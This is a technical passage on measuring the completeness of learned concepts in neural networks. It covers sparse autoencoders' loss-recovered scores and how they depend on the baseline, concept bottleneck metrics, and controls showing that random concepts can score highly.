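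Impact is also an imperfect measure of what the model uses. The ten PCA components together raised agreement with BERT from about 25 percent to 99.8 percent, but removing any one of them barely changed the predictions, so any nine must be nearly as good as all ten. Removing concepts one at a time gives every concept in such a set an impact near zero, as it would for two copies of "stripes".

Zhao and colleagues mask the concept in the decoder's input, so the concept's impact reflects how much the decoder relies on it, which may differ from how much the model does. Testing the model itself would require removing the concept's direction from the original activations and passing the rest through $h$.

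In their synthetic experiment, they adapted the fifteen-shape images so that some irrelevant shapes tended to appear with relevant ones, and they varied the strength of the link. HI-Concept had a higher impact than the method of Yeh and colleagues at every strength, even when the shapes were independent and there was no misleading correlation to remove (0.102 against 0.070). At least part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than avoiding misleading concepts. The results table gives recovery and impact but not how many of the five relevant shapes each method found, which would have been a more direct test.

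Zhao and colleagues also compared HI-Concept's explanations with human judgment. Four people read 100 news articles and chose up to three words they thought caused each predicted topic. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for the older method. This suggests that its concepts make sense to people. But the annotators were guessing at BERT's reasons, so a concept could match their choices without matching what BERT does.

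### How many concepts to look for

On the four-topic news task, Zhao and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts. Average impact was highest with five concepts, but recovery was better with ten. Training failed with 50 and 100.

Extra concepts can't hurt the best possible decoder, so the failure comes from training. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to noise from the extra concepts. Average impact falls between five and ten concepts, perhaps partly because spreading the same total effect over twice as many concepts halves the average, even if the explanation is no worse.

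The concepts' keywords tended to become more coherent, though unevenly, as the number of concepts increased. The best number of concepts may therefore differ for impact, accurate recovery and topic coherence. Zhao and colleagues recommend more concepts for tasks with more classes. They also discard concepts whose impact is close to zero after training, so a user who asks for slightly too many still gets a useful list.

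### Loss recovered in sparse autoencoders

Language models need many more concepts. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict a probability for every possible next token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder converts the activations at each token into thousands or millions of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its linear decoder converts those values back into approximate activations. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person could name. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) was trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 and has 16 million features.

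The feature values play the part of concept scores, and the autoencoder's decoder plays the part of $g$. To test whether the features are sufficient, researchers replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. *Beyond Redundancy* describes the standard measurement, which takes three runs on the same text:

1. Run the unchanged model and record its loss, $L_{\text{original}}$.
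2. Replace the activations with the reconstruction and record $L_{\text{reconstructed}}$.
3. Replace the activations with zeros and record $L_{\text{zero}}$.

The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Like η, the loss recovered score divides the concepts' improvement over a baseline by the full model's improvement over the same baseline. It uses average log loss instead of accuracy, and its baseline is the loss with zeroed activations instead of chance. The log loss is usually in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

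*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) treats a high score as a sign that the autoencoder has captured the features most important to the model's predictions. That depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.5 with the reconstruction and to 12.0 with zeros. Then

$$\frac{12.0 - 3.5}{12.0 - 3.0} = \frac{8.5}{9.0} \approx 0.94$$

If the baseline loss were 7.5 instead, the same reconstruction would score

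$$\frac{7.5 - 3.5}{7.5 - 3.0} = \frac{4.0}{4.5} \approx 0.89$$

The apparent shortfall nearly doubles, from about 6 to 11 percent, although neither the autoencoder nor the model has changed. In both cases, the reconstruction adds 0.5 nats to the loss, which raises the perplexity from 20 to 33. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

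A loss of 12.0 is a strange zero point because it is worse than assigning every token the same probability, which gives a loss of only 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000. The rest of the network was not trained with zeroed activations, so it can assign high probability to the wrong tokens. The closest counterpart to the chance level in η is the loss of a model that predicts tokens from their overall frequency, without using context. A worse baseline inflates the score, just as setting $a_r$ too low inflates η.

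Another option is to replace the activations with their average. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use both zeros and averages as baselines, and that scores computed with different baselines aren't comparable.

### What a score near 1 can hide

Gao and colleagues made the same criticism of zeroing in 2024, arguing that even a poor explanation of the model's behavior can score highly. Their GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2 percent, and they estimated that a language model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining computation would match the loss GPT-4 had with the reconstruction in place. This comparison makes the missing 1.8 percent easier to interpret, but it requires a series of models trained with different amounts of computation, which few outside researchers have for a commercial model.

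Researchers still use the zeroing baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as the main check on whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behavior, testing on 1,000 held-out texts of 128 tokens each.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reports the raw increase in loss for nine language models, four of which are in the table. The last two columns combine the measured losses with invented baselines of 12.0 and 7.5 to show the effect of the baseline, and are not published scores.

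| Model | Original loss | Increase with reconstruction | Increase in perplexity | Score with baseline 12.0 | Score with baseline 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12% | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 27% | 0.974 | 0.947 |

With the higher baseline, all four scores lie between 0.97 and 1, so it is easy to miss that Pythia-6.9B's perplexity rises about three times as much as Llama's. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that a reconstruction at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. That is an increase in loss of 0.47 nats, close to the increase in the invented example. With a zeroed loss of 12.0, the reconstruction would still score about 0.95.

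The raw increase in loss avoids the choice of baseline, but it depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so, like an η computed from true labels, it can stay the same when the model's behavior changes. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new probabilities for the next token, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

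### Training autoencoders on the model's output

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to reproduce activations, which doesn't reward the decoder for computing the answer itself, as training the decoder for η does. The drawback, which PCA shares, is that reproducing activations favors high-variance directions, whether or not they affect the output.

In a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, a standard autoencoder devoted 593 features to a group around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction at every token after the first barely changed the model's output. A second autoencoder, trained to keep the model's output the same and to reproduce the activations of later layers, needed only two features around that direction. With the same number of active features per token, it increased loss by less than 45 percent as much as the standard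 autoencoder did.

This is a version of the approach that Yeh and colleagues took, with the KL divergence in place of the log probability of the label. Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the features describe how the original model produced it. When Braun and colleagues trained only on the output, different random starting points gave different features, and the reconstruction led the model to its answers through computations that differed from the original ones.

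### Similar scores from different features

Even when loss-recovered scores are trustworthy, autoencoders with similar scores can learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Loss recovered differed only modestly at 5 million tokens and was generally very close at 25 and 50 million. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token version, rising to 29 percent at 50 million.

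Earlier studies found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features, so less data is not the only reason for the mismatch. But the comparison shows that the score gives little information about which features an analyst has found. The mixtures of stripes and grass are a simple example of how many different lists can carry the same information.

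Features that score well on recovery may also be harder to describe. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations chosen to be as varied as possible. Training on random activations preserved the loss better, but training on varied ones produced features that another language model could describe more accurately in 79 percent of comparisons.

Tests against known properties give similar results. In language models trained on board games, researchers can check whether the features reveal the position of the pieces. Shi and colleagues report that one type of autoencoder had a higher loss-recovered score than another, but the second type represented the positions as well or better. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern for reconstruction error. It compares features with estimates of named concepts,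 obtained from pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. The autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error matched those estimates less well than the paper's own method, which had a higher error.

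## Scoring named concepts in bottleneck models

For each photograph, a named concept has both an annotator's label and a score computed by the model, while a discovered concept has only a value computed from the network's activations. An analyst can measure the completeness of a bottleneck model's concepts with three different sets of numbers. For each set, the analyst trains a classifier on those numbers alone and rescales its accuracy as in η, using a black-box model (one trained for the same task without a concept layer) as the reference.

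- True-label completeness uses the annotators' yes-or-no labels.
- Predicted-concept completeness uses the model's own yes-or-no answers, for example by counting any score above 0.5 as yes.
- Full-score completeness uses the exact scores that the model passes to its label predictor.

Suppose a bottleneck model for the four animals uses stripes, hooves and grass. Its stripes score is 0.9 for most zebras, 0.4 for one zebra in ten, and 0.1 for horses and cows. As in the earlier example of leakage, its hooves score is 0.9 for horses and 0.8 for cows. All its other scores are above 0.5 when the concept is present and below 0.5 when it is absent.

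| Information given to the classifier | Best accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 75% | 0.67 |
| Predicted yes-or-no answers | 72.5% | 0.63 |
| Full scores | 100% | 1.00 |

The true labels can't separate horses from cows. The model's yes-or-no answers also confuse a tenth of the zebras with horses and cows. The full scores identify every animal because they keep the differences between 0.4 and 0.1 and between 0.8 and 0.9. An analyst who measured completeness only with the full scores would see no reason to add "mane" to the list.

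Full-score completeness can't be lower than predicted-concept completeness if the classifiers are the best possible, because the yes-or-no answers are computed from the scores. True-label completeness can be higher or lower than either. If the model recognized every stripe but missed the hooves of half the cows, then "no stripes, no hooves" would identify those cows. These mistakes would raise accuracy from the yes-or-no answers to 87.5 percent and completeness to 0.83.

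### Complete and incomplete datasets

Researchers usually call a dataset "complete" when its true concept labels determine the class. The standard example is CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, which has 200 species and 112 concepts in 28 groups such as wing color and size. Espinosa Zarlenga explains that CUB counts as complete because each species has a unique combination of the 112 concept labels.

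These answers describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A bird photographed from behind has the same breast color label as one facing the camera, so the labels can contain information that the photograph doesn't show. If a black-box model is right 80 percent of the time, true-label completeness is (100 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 1.25. A bottleneck model has to work from the photographs, so it can make many mistakes even when the true labels are complete.

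Espinosa Zarlenga makes an incomplete version of CUB by keeping 7 of its 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. He also uses a version of AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, with 9 of its 85 concepts. "Incomplete" here means only that concepts were removed. The remaining concepts may still be enough to tell the species apart, since 22 yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish far more than CUB's 200 species. He doesn't report how many species still have a unique profile.

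What he does report is accuracy. Bottleneck models lose accuracy on CUB as he reduces the number of concepts, and the size of the loss depends on how he trained them. There are three common training schemes:

- Independent training fits the label predictor to the annotators' true labels, separately from the part of the model that predicts the concepts.
- Sequential training first fits the concept predictor, then fits the label predictor to its output.
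- Joint training fits both parts at once, so errors in the final label also change how the model computes concept scores.

Independently trained models are affected most. Their label predictor is trained only on true concept labels, so it can't learn that a hooves score of 0.8 suggests a cow. Joint training can even push the concept predictor to produce score differences that help predict the label. With 22 concepts, the independent model classified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the same concepts, trained with an additional loss, reached 73.3 percent. If the second accuracy is the reference, the independent model's completeness score is about 0.65.

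An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen one and reruns the model's prediction. This can show which kind of completeness a model has. In the AwA2 experiment, jointly trained models with the same additional loss started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell as Espinosa Zarlenga replaced their concept scores with true labels. We should expect this drop if the scores contain useful information that the nine true labels lack.

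### Reading completeness off the accuracy gap

Many recent bottleneck models take their concepts from a language model, which lists phrases that describe each class. A vision-language model then scores how well each phrase matches an image. The images have no true concept labels from which to compute completeness, so researchers often treat a bottleneck model's shortfall in accuracy relative to a black-box model as a sign of missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, for example, infers from such gaps that automatically generated concept lists lack information.

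The gap mixes together several things:

- The list may lack a concept that the task needs.
- The model may predict the listed concepts badly.
- The label predictor, which is often linear, may be too simple for tasks like XOR.
- The two models may differ in their architecture or training.
- Leakage may narrow the gap and hide a missing concept.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show how much the gap can change when the concepts stay the same. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a linear classifier on the network's activations was right 91.3 percent of the time, and their bottleneck model 82.3 percent. When they trained the label predictor to imitate the linear classifier's output as well as to predict the labels, the bottleneck model's accuracy rose to 85.5 percent, and the gap fell from 9.0 to 5.8 points. At least 3.2 points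 of the original gap therefore came from training and not from the list of concepts.

The choice of vision-language model had an even larger effect. With the same image network and this improved training, the gap was 1.2 points when SigLIP supplied the concept scores and 5.7 points when SAIL did. An analyst using the shortcut would call the same list nearly complete with SigLIP and clearly lacking with SAIL.

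True concept labels, even for a sample of inputs, can help show why a bottleneck model is less accurate than a black-box model. Suppose two bottleneck models are 80 percent accurate and a black-box model is 90 percent accurate. For each bottleneck model, the analyst trains a new classifier to predict the task label from the true concept labels. If the first model's concepts allow 98 percent accuracy, its concept list is fine and the model needs to predict those concepts better. If the second model's concepts allow only 81 percent, better concept predictions will barely help, and the list probably needs more concepts. The new classifier has to be flexible enough to combine the concepts, or its own limits will look like missing concepts.

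### Goodness of Concepts

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a list before anyone trains a bottleneck model. Their Goodness of Concepts metric checks whether each image matches a few of the concepts strongly or many of them about equally. The dataset-level form has four steps:

1. Use a vision-language model to measure the similarity between an image and each concept's text. Subtract the mean similarity in the training data and divide by the standard deviation.
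2. Keep the 100 highest values. Entropy tends to be larger for longer lists, and this cutoff makes it possible to compare lists of different lengths.
3. Turn the values $c_1, \dots, c_{100}$ into probabilities that add up to 1, using $p_k = e^{c_k} / \sum_j e^{c_j}$.
4. Compute the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ and average it over all images.

A lower $H$ is better. Its maximum is $\ln 100$, about 4.61, when all 100 concepts match equally well. As with perplexity, $e^H$ gives an effective number of concepts.

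The class-level form averages the values over all images of a class before applying the cutoff, then averages the entropies over the classes. This reduces the influence of things that appear in an image but have little to do with its class. If a few zebra photographs include a jeep, "jeep" can dominate the profiles of those images, but it has almost no weight in the average zebra profile.

Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with words from an article on Roman law and with random strings of letters. With SAIL as the vision-language model, the dataset-level results were as follows, with effective numbers of concepts in parentheses:

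| Concepts | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 (39) | 4.305 (74) | 3.077 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.504 (90) | 4.491 (89) | 4.505 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.565 (96) | 4.553 (95) | 4.566 (96) |

Unlike η, the metric reflects whether the words are related to the images. It is also easy to compute, because it requires no concept labels or trained bottleneck model.

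The results are much less convincing with other vision-language models. In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Roman-law words got a better dataset-level score than the relevant concepts, although Tapli and colleagues describe the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as clear for all four models they tried. With the widely used model CLIP, the Roman-law words scored 4.422 on the bird photographs and the true bird attributes scored 4.456, where lower is better. The class-level scores look better, with only 2 such cases in 12, but three of the four class-level columns for the birds repeat the dataset-level figures exactly, which may be a copying error.

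A good score also doesn't imply high accuracy. SAIL gave the relevant ImageNet100 concepts the best (lowest) score of the four vision-language models, 3.660 against about 4.5 for the others. Yet bottleneck models trained with SAIL's scores were the least accurate with all four image networks tested. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold works across vision-language models, so an analyst can only compare lists scored by the same model.

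Even then, the metric can't establish completeness, because it doesn't compare classes. If every horse and cow strongly matches "hooves" and no other concept, both classes have sharply peaked profiles with low entropy, but the profiles are identical. Adding "mane" would separate the classes but could worsen the score by spreading the horses' profile over two concepts.

Tapli and colleagues also used the metric to clean up a list that was three quarters bird attributes and one quarter random strings. When they removed the concepts whose removal lowered entropy most, 17.9 percent of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7 percent when they removed concepts at random. Random removal should have given about 25 percent, so it isn't clear what these figures measure.

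### The smallest subset that keeps performance

A list can be complete and still be much longer than it needs to be. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, look for a small subset of the concepts that works as well as the whole list. Their bottleneck model, also called ReCBM, learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others and which exclude each other. It can therefore fill in a missing concept from the ones it has. The search works as follows:

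1. Rank the concepts. A concept ranks high if a small change in its value changes the output for the correct class a lot, and if the model mostly keeps its own prediction for that concept instead of revising it to fit related ones.
2. Keep the top-ranked concepts and mark the rest as unknown, with a value of 0.5 and the highest possible uncertainty.
3. Let the model fill in the unknown concepts and predict the label.
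4. Divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with all the concepts. Do the same for concept F1, which measures how well the model identifies the concepts that are present.
5. Find the shortest top section of the ranking for which both ratios reach a target, then drop any concept that turns out not to be needed.

| Dataset | All concepts | 90% target | 95% target | 98% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
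| CUB | 112 | 64 | 88 | 94 | 99 |
| White blood cells | 24 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Synthetic login events | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The table shows how many more concepts each further gain requires, which a single η for the whole list doesn't. On the bird data, 64 concepts meet the 90 percent target, and reaching 100 percent takes another 35.

These aren't the smallest numbers of concepts needed to predict the label. The search also requires the model to reconstruct all the other concepts, so it has to keep any concept that is hard to guess, even one that is useless for telling species apart. It checks only sections of one ranking, so it can also miss a smaller combination.

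The more serious limitation is that the targets are relative to ReCBM with its full list. If the full list is "stripes, hooves, grass" and ReCBM is 75 percent accurate with it, a subset that is also 75 percent accurate meets the 100 percent target, even if the black-box model is always right and "mane" is missing from the list. The ratio only measures how much the subset loses compared with the full list, so η is needed to measure how much the full list loses compared with the black-box model.

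Sui and colleagues also search for a separate subset for each class, and these subsets look much smaller. They found subsets for 166 of the 200 bird species, averaging 8.4 concepts each. The California gull's subset has only one concept, a white forehead, which is also one of the two concepts in the ivory gull's subset.

The search for a species uses only validation images of that species, about six on average, so it does not penalize a concept subset that makes the model classify other birds as, for example, California gulls. Sui and colleagues then test the subsets on all species, using true labels for the chosen concepts, and report an average balanced accuracy of 97.4 percent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of the species' own images that the model accepts and the share of all other images that it rejects.

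A model can reach that figure and still confuse many species. Suppose it accepts every California gull but also every bird of ten other species. It still rejects 189 of the 199 other species, or 95 percent, so its balanced accuracy is 97.5 percent. If all species are equally common, only one in eleven of the birds it accepts is a California gull.

### Concepts needed for 90, 95 and 98 percent

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, build the list up from nothing instead of cutting it down. Their method, AnyBottle, starts with the features of a sparse autoencoder and names the useful ones afterwards. It first trains a black-box classifier on the same activations. In each round it then does the following:

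1. Fit a linear prediction of the black-box classifier's outputs from the concepts chosen so far.
2. Pick the inputs with the largest errors, and find the parts of them that matter to the black-box classifier but not to the current bottleneck model.
3. Among the features active in those parts, add the one that best accounts for the remaining error, and retrain the label predictor.

The rounds stop when, for example, the bottleneck model is nearly as accurate as the black-box classifier or has stopped improving. AnyBottle then trains a final label predictor on concept lists kept in order of discovery and cut off at random points, so that it can work with the first five concepts, the first twenty, or all of them. C@90 is the smallest number of concepts, counted from the start of the list, needed to reach 90 percent of the full list's accuracy. C@95 and C@98 use thresholds of 95 and 98 percent.

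C@90 is 27 or fewer for three of the six image datasets, but it is 135 for photographs of skin lesions, where C@98 is more than twice as high. The same label predictor can also stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to reach 90 percent confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95 percent on one of a polar bear.

These counts measure the length of the explanation, which η does not. To compare them with η, an analyst has to subtract chance accuracy from both the required accuracy and the full accuracy. On a set of news articles in four topics, accuracy with the full list was 90.4 percent, so C@90 requires 81.3 percent. Chance is 25 percent, so the completeness at C@90 is (81.3 − 25) / (90.4 − 25), or 0.86 rather than 0.90.

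The counts also depend on whether the concept scores are graded or yes-or-no. When Stammer and colleagues replaced graded scores with yes-or-no values, the full list grew from 34 concepts to 90 for one ten-class image set, and from 166 to 335 for a set of 102 kinds of flowers. A short list of graded scores may therefore carry as much information as a long list of yes-or-no scores, so two counts are comparable only if both methods use the same kind of score. The counts also depend on the order in which concepts are discovered, since a different order might reach the same accuracy with fewer concepts.

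Like ReCBM's targets, C@90 is relative to the method's own full list, which can be misleading, as one experiment shows. The task was to identify the role of sentences in medical abstracts, such as describing the methods or the results. This time the black-box classifier was a language model with no training for the task, and it was right only about 28 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five roles. AnyBottle chose about 23 concepts and reached 43.8 percent, with a C@90 of 20.

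A linear classifier using the autoencoder's 7,853 active features reached 70.9 percent on the same task. Relative to that classifier, the full list has a completeness of (43.8 − 20) / (70.9 − 20), or 0.47. The first 20 concepts make a short explanation, but their completeness is about 0.38. If the target had been 90 percent of the linear classifier's accuracy, no number of concepts on the list would have reached it.

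## How meaningless concepts earn high scores, and the controls that expose them

Suppose a layer of a network has three activations and the third is 0 for every input, so each input gives a point $(z_1, z_2, 0)$. An analyst picks two directions arbitrarily, $(1, 2, 5)$ and $(1, -1, 3)$, and treats them as concepts. The plain inner products are

$$s_1 = z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

The 5 and the 3 have no effect because they only ever multiply 0. A decoder can recover the activations by solving the two equations:

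$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + 2s_2}{3}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{3}$$

For the activations (2, 1, 0), the scores are 4 and 1, and the decoder returns 2 and 1. For every input, the frozen upper part of the network receives the same activations as before and gives the same answer, so η is 1. Almost any other pair of directions would work. A pair fails only if one direction is a multiple of the other on the first two activations, as (2, 4, 1) is of (1, 2, 5).

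Yeh and colleagues' trimming and normalizing steps make exact recovery harder but don't prevent high scores. Trimming turns negative scores into 0, but if the analyst adds the opposite of each direction to the list, one direction in each pair keeps the score's magnitude. Normalizing discards the overall size of the activations, but that size doesn't affect the predicted class if the upper part of the model is a linear layer without constant terms.

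### How many random directions are enough

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this result for bottleneck models that add a concept layer to a frozen network. Their theorem compares a linear function of the $d$ activations, $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, with the best linear imitation of it that uses only $k$ concept scores. It has two other conditions:

- The activations vary in every direction, which means that their variance matrix is positive definite.
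- Each concept score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

Let $E(k)$ be the squared error of the best imitation, averaged over inputs and over random draws of the weights. Then

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

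where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as the number of concepts grows. With 512 activations, it has halved at 256 random concepts and reaches 0 at 512. For a classifier, the theorem applies to the output for each class.

The worked case doesn't satisfy the conditions, because its third activation never varies. It needed only two concepts, although $d$ is 3. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a result that covers it. They assume that the activations lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions, that the original classifier is linear before its final conversion to probabilities, and that the concept weights are random as before. Then $m$ random concepts are enough to recover every activation exactly, however large $d$ is. If the columns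 of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and $P$ contains the random weights, the recovery formula is

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}s$$

where $s$ contains the scores and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves the equations as the worked case did by hand. The result still holds if a reversible function such as tanh changes each score afterwards.

Real activations rarely lie in an exactly flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues point to evidence that they often lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. In that case, enough random concepts approximately preserve the distances between activations, and the number needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only with the logarithm of $d$. A flexible label predictor could then learn to undo the random projection, though this is a weaker guarantee than exact recovery.

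They also tested random concepts on four image datasets by drawing random directions, freezing them, and training only a sparse linear label predictor. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations with less error. Published methods with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random directions.

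Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, ran a similar test with words. They built phrases of one to five randomly chosen English words and used the vision-language model CLIP to score how well each phrase matched each photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. A linear classifier on CLIP's 512 activations was 94.6 percent accurate, and this accuracy is the reference for the completeness scores in the table.

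| Random phrases | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 0.63 |
| 16 | 72.0% | 0.73 |
| 32 | 84.0% | 0.87 |
| 64 | 89.8% | 0.94 |
| 128 | 91.3% | 0.96 |
| 512 | 92.6% | 0.98 |

A list of 128 random phrases would pass the completeness score of 0.95 that Yeh and colleagues usually aim for. At 64 phrases, completeness is already 0.94, although the theorem's bound for normally distributed weights would have fallen by only an eighth. One reason for this gap is that the theorem bounds the squared error of the outputs, and roughly approximated outputs can still be highest for the right class.

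Tapli and colleagues trace some of these results to models in which both the concept layer and the label predictor are linear. Two linear steps are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts, training can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are. On ImageNet100, such models were more than 85 percent accurate when the concepts were random strings or words from the article on Roman law. The linear classifier was 91.3 percent accurate, so these concepts had a completeness of at least 0.93. Their remedy is a non-linear concept layer, which rules out this shortcut, but meaningless concepts can still score well with such a layer.

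### Leakage through graded scores

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five, so both concept labels were "no" for every image and the labels alone could predict parity with only 50 percent accuracy. They first trained a network with two hidden layers to predict the concepts, without showing it which digits were even. A second network, trained to predict parity from the two concept probabilities, was 69 percent accurate. Measured against a perfect classifier, the predicted concepts have a completeness of 0.38, although the true labels have a completeness of 0.

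This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so two images that are clearly not fours can still get different probabilities. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they vary most, and that position alone predicted parity with 86 percent accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with random ones, using only images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1 and labeled an image "yes" if the weighted sum of its pixels fell below a random cutoff. The table compares these yes-or-no labels (hard concepts) with the graded scores from a network trained to predict them (soft concepts). The reference for completeness is the 99 percent accuracy of a model trained on the pixels.

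| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Completeness, hard | Completeness, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Soft concepts did better than hard ones at every list length, and the gap widened as the list grew. Hard concepts also became predictive but leveled off at about 78 percent, probably partly because Mahinpei and colleagues drew only positive weights. With such weights, every concept mostly measures how much ink the image contains, so the hundredth concept adds little to the first fifty. Hard concepts that pointed in more varied directions might have done better.

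Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the task label. Leakage between concepts means that the score contains more information about another concept $j$ than the true label does:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

Leakage of the label means that the score contains more information about the task label than the true concept label does:

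$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The right-hand sides account for real associations between concepts. If animals with hooves usually stand on grass, an accurate "hooves" score should carry some information about grass, and only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

Leakage between concepts raises the completeness score when the list has no accurate score for the other concept. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Each number was equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model's concept list covered only two of them. The true labels of those two concepts allow at most 75 percent accuracy, but a model trained jointly on the concepts and the task was more than 90 percent accurate. Each of its two concept scores helped to predict the sign of the missing number, with an AUC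 of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) If the list already has an accurate score for the other concept, completeness may not rise, but the leaking concept can take some of the other concept's ConceptSHAP credit.

Label leakage raises the completeness score more directly. Suppose a task has ten classes and every photograph contains grass. A jointly trained model could give "grass" a score of 0.90 for the first class, 0.91 for the second, and so on up to 0.99. Every score correctly indicates that grass is present, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. Each score also identifies the class, so this single concept has a completeness of 1.

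### Scores at every position

Even without leakage, a short list of concepts can carry a lot of information because each concept is scored at every grid cell. The VGG-16 layer described earlier has 49 cells, so ten concepts give the decoder 490 numbers per photograph. Each concept's scores in effect form a 7-by-7 thumbnail of the image. The "grass" thumbnail has low values where the animal stands, so it shows the animal's rough outline, which a decoder might use to tell horses from cows. A person reading "grass" on the list would then misunderstand how the concept helps, even though all 49 scores could describe the grass accurately.

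Ten random directions also produce ten thumbnails, so a comparison based on ten numbers would understate how much information reaches the decoder. The proofs about random directions don't apply directly, because the same ten directions are used for all 49 cells.

An analyst can measure the effect by keeping only each concept's highest score across the grid, which leaves ten numbers, and fitting a new decoder to them. The drop in completeness shows how much the decoder gained from the arrangement and repetition of matches. Some of that information, such as the spacing of the hooves, is legitimate, so a drop doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningless.

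### Comparing with the same number of random concepts

The most direct control is to score a random list of the same length, with the same layout, decoder design and training data. The analyst should score several random lists, because the scores of short lists vary a lot. With eight random phrases, Wang and Paschke measured accuracies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

They also compared random phrases with concepts that a language model had written for each dataset. The last column of the table replaces chance in the formula for η with the accuracy of the random phrases, so it shows how much of the gap between random phrases and the linear classifier the written concepts close.

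| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | Written concepts | Linear classifier | Completeness of written concepts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
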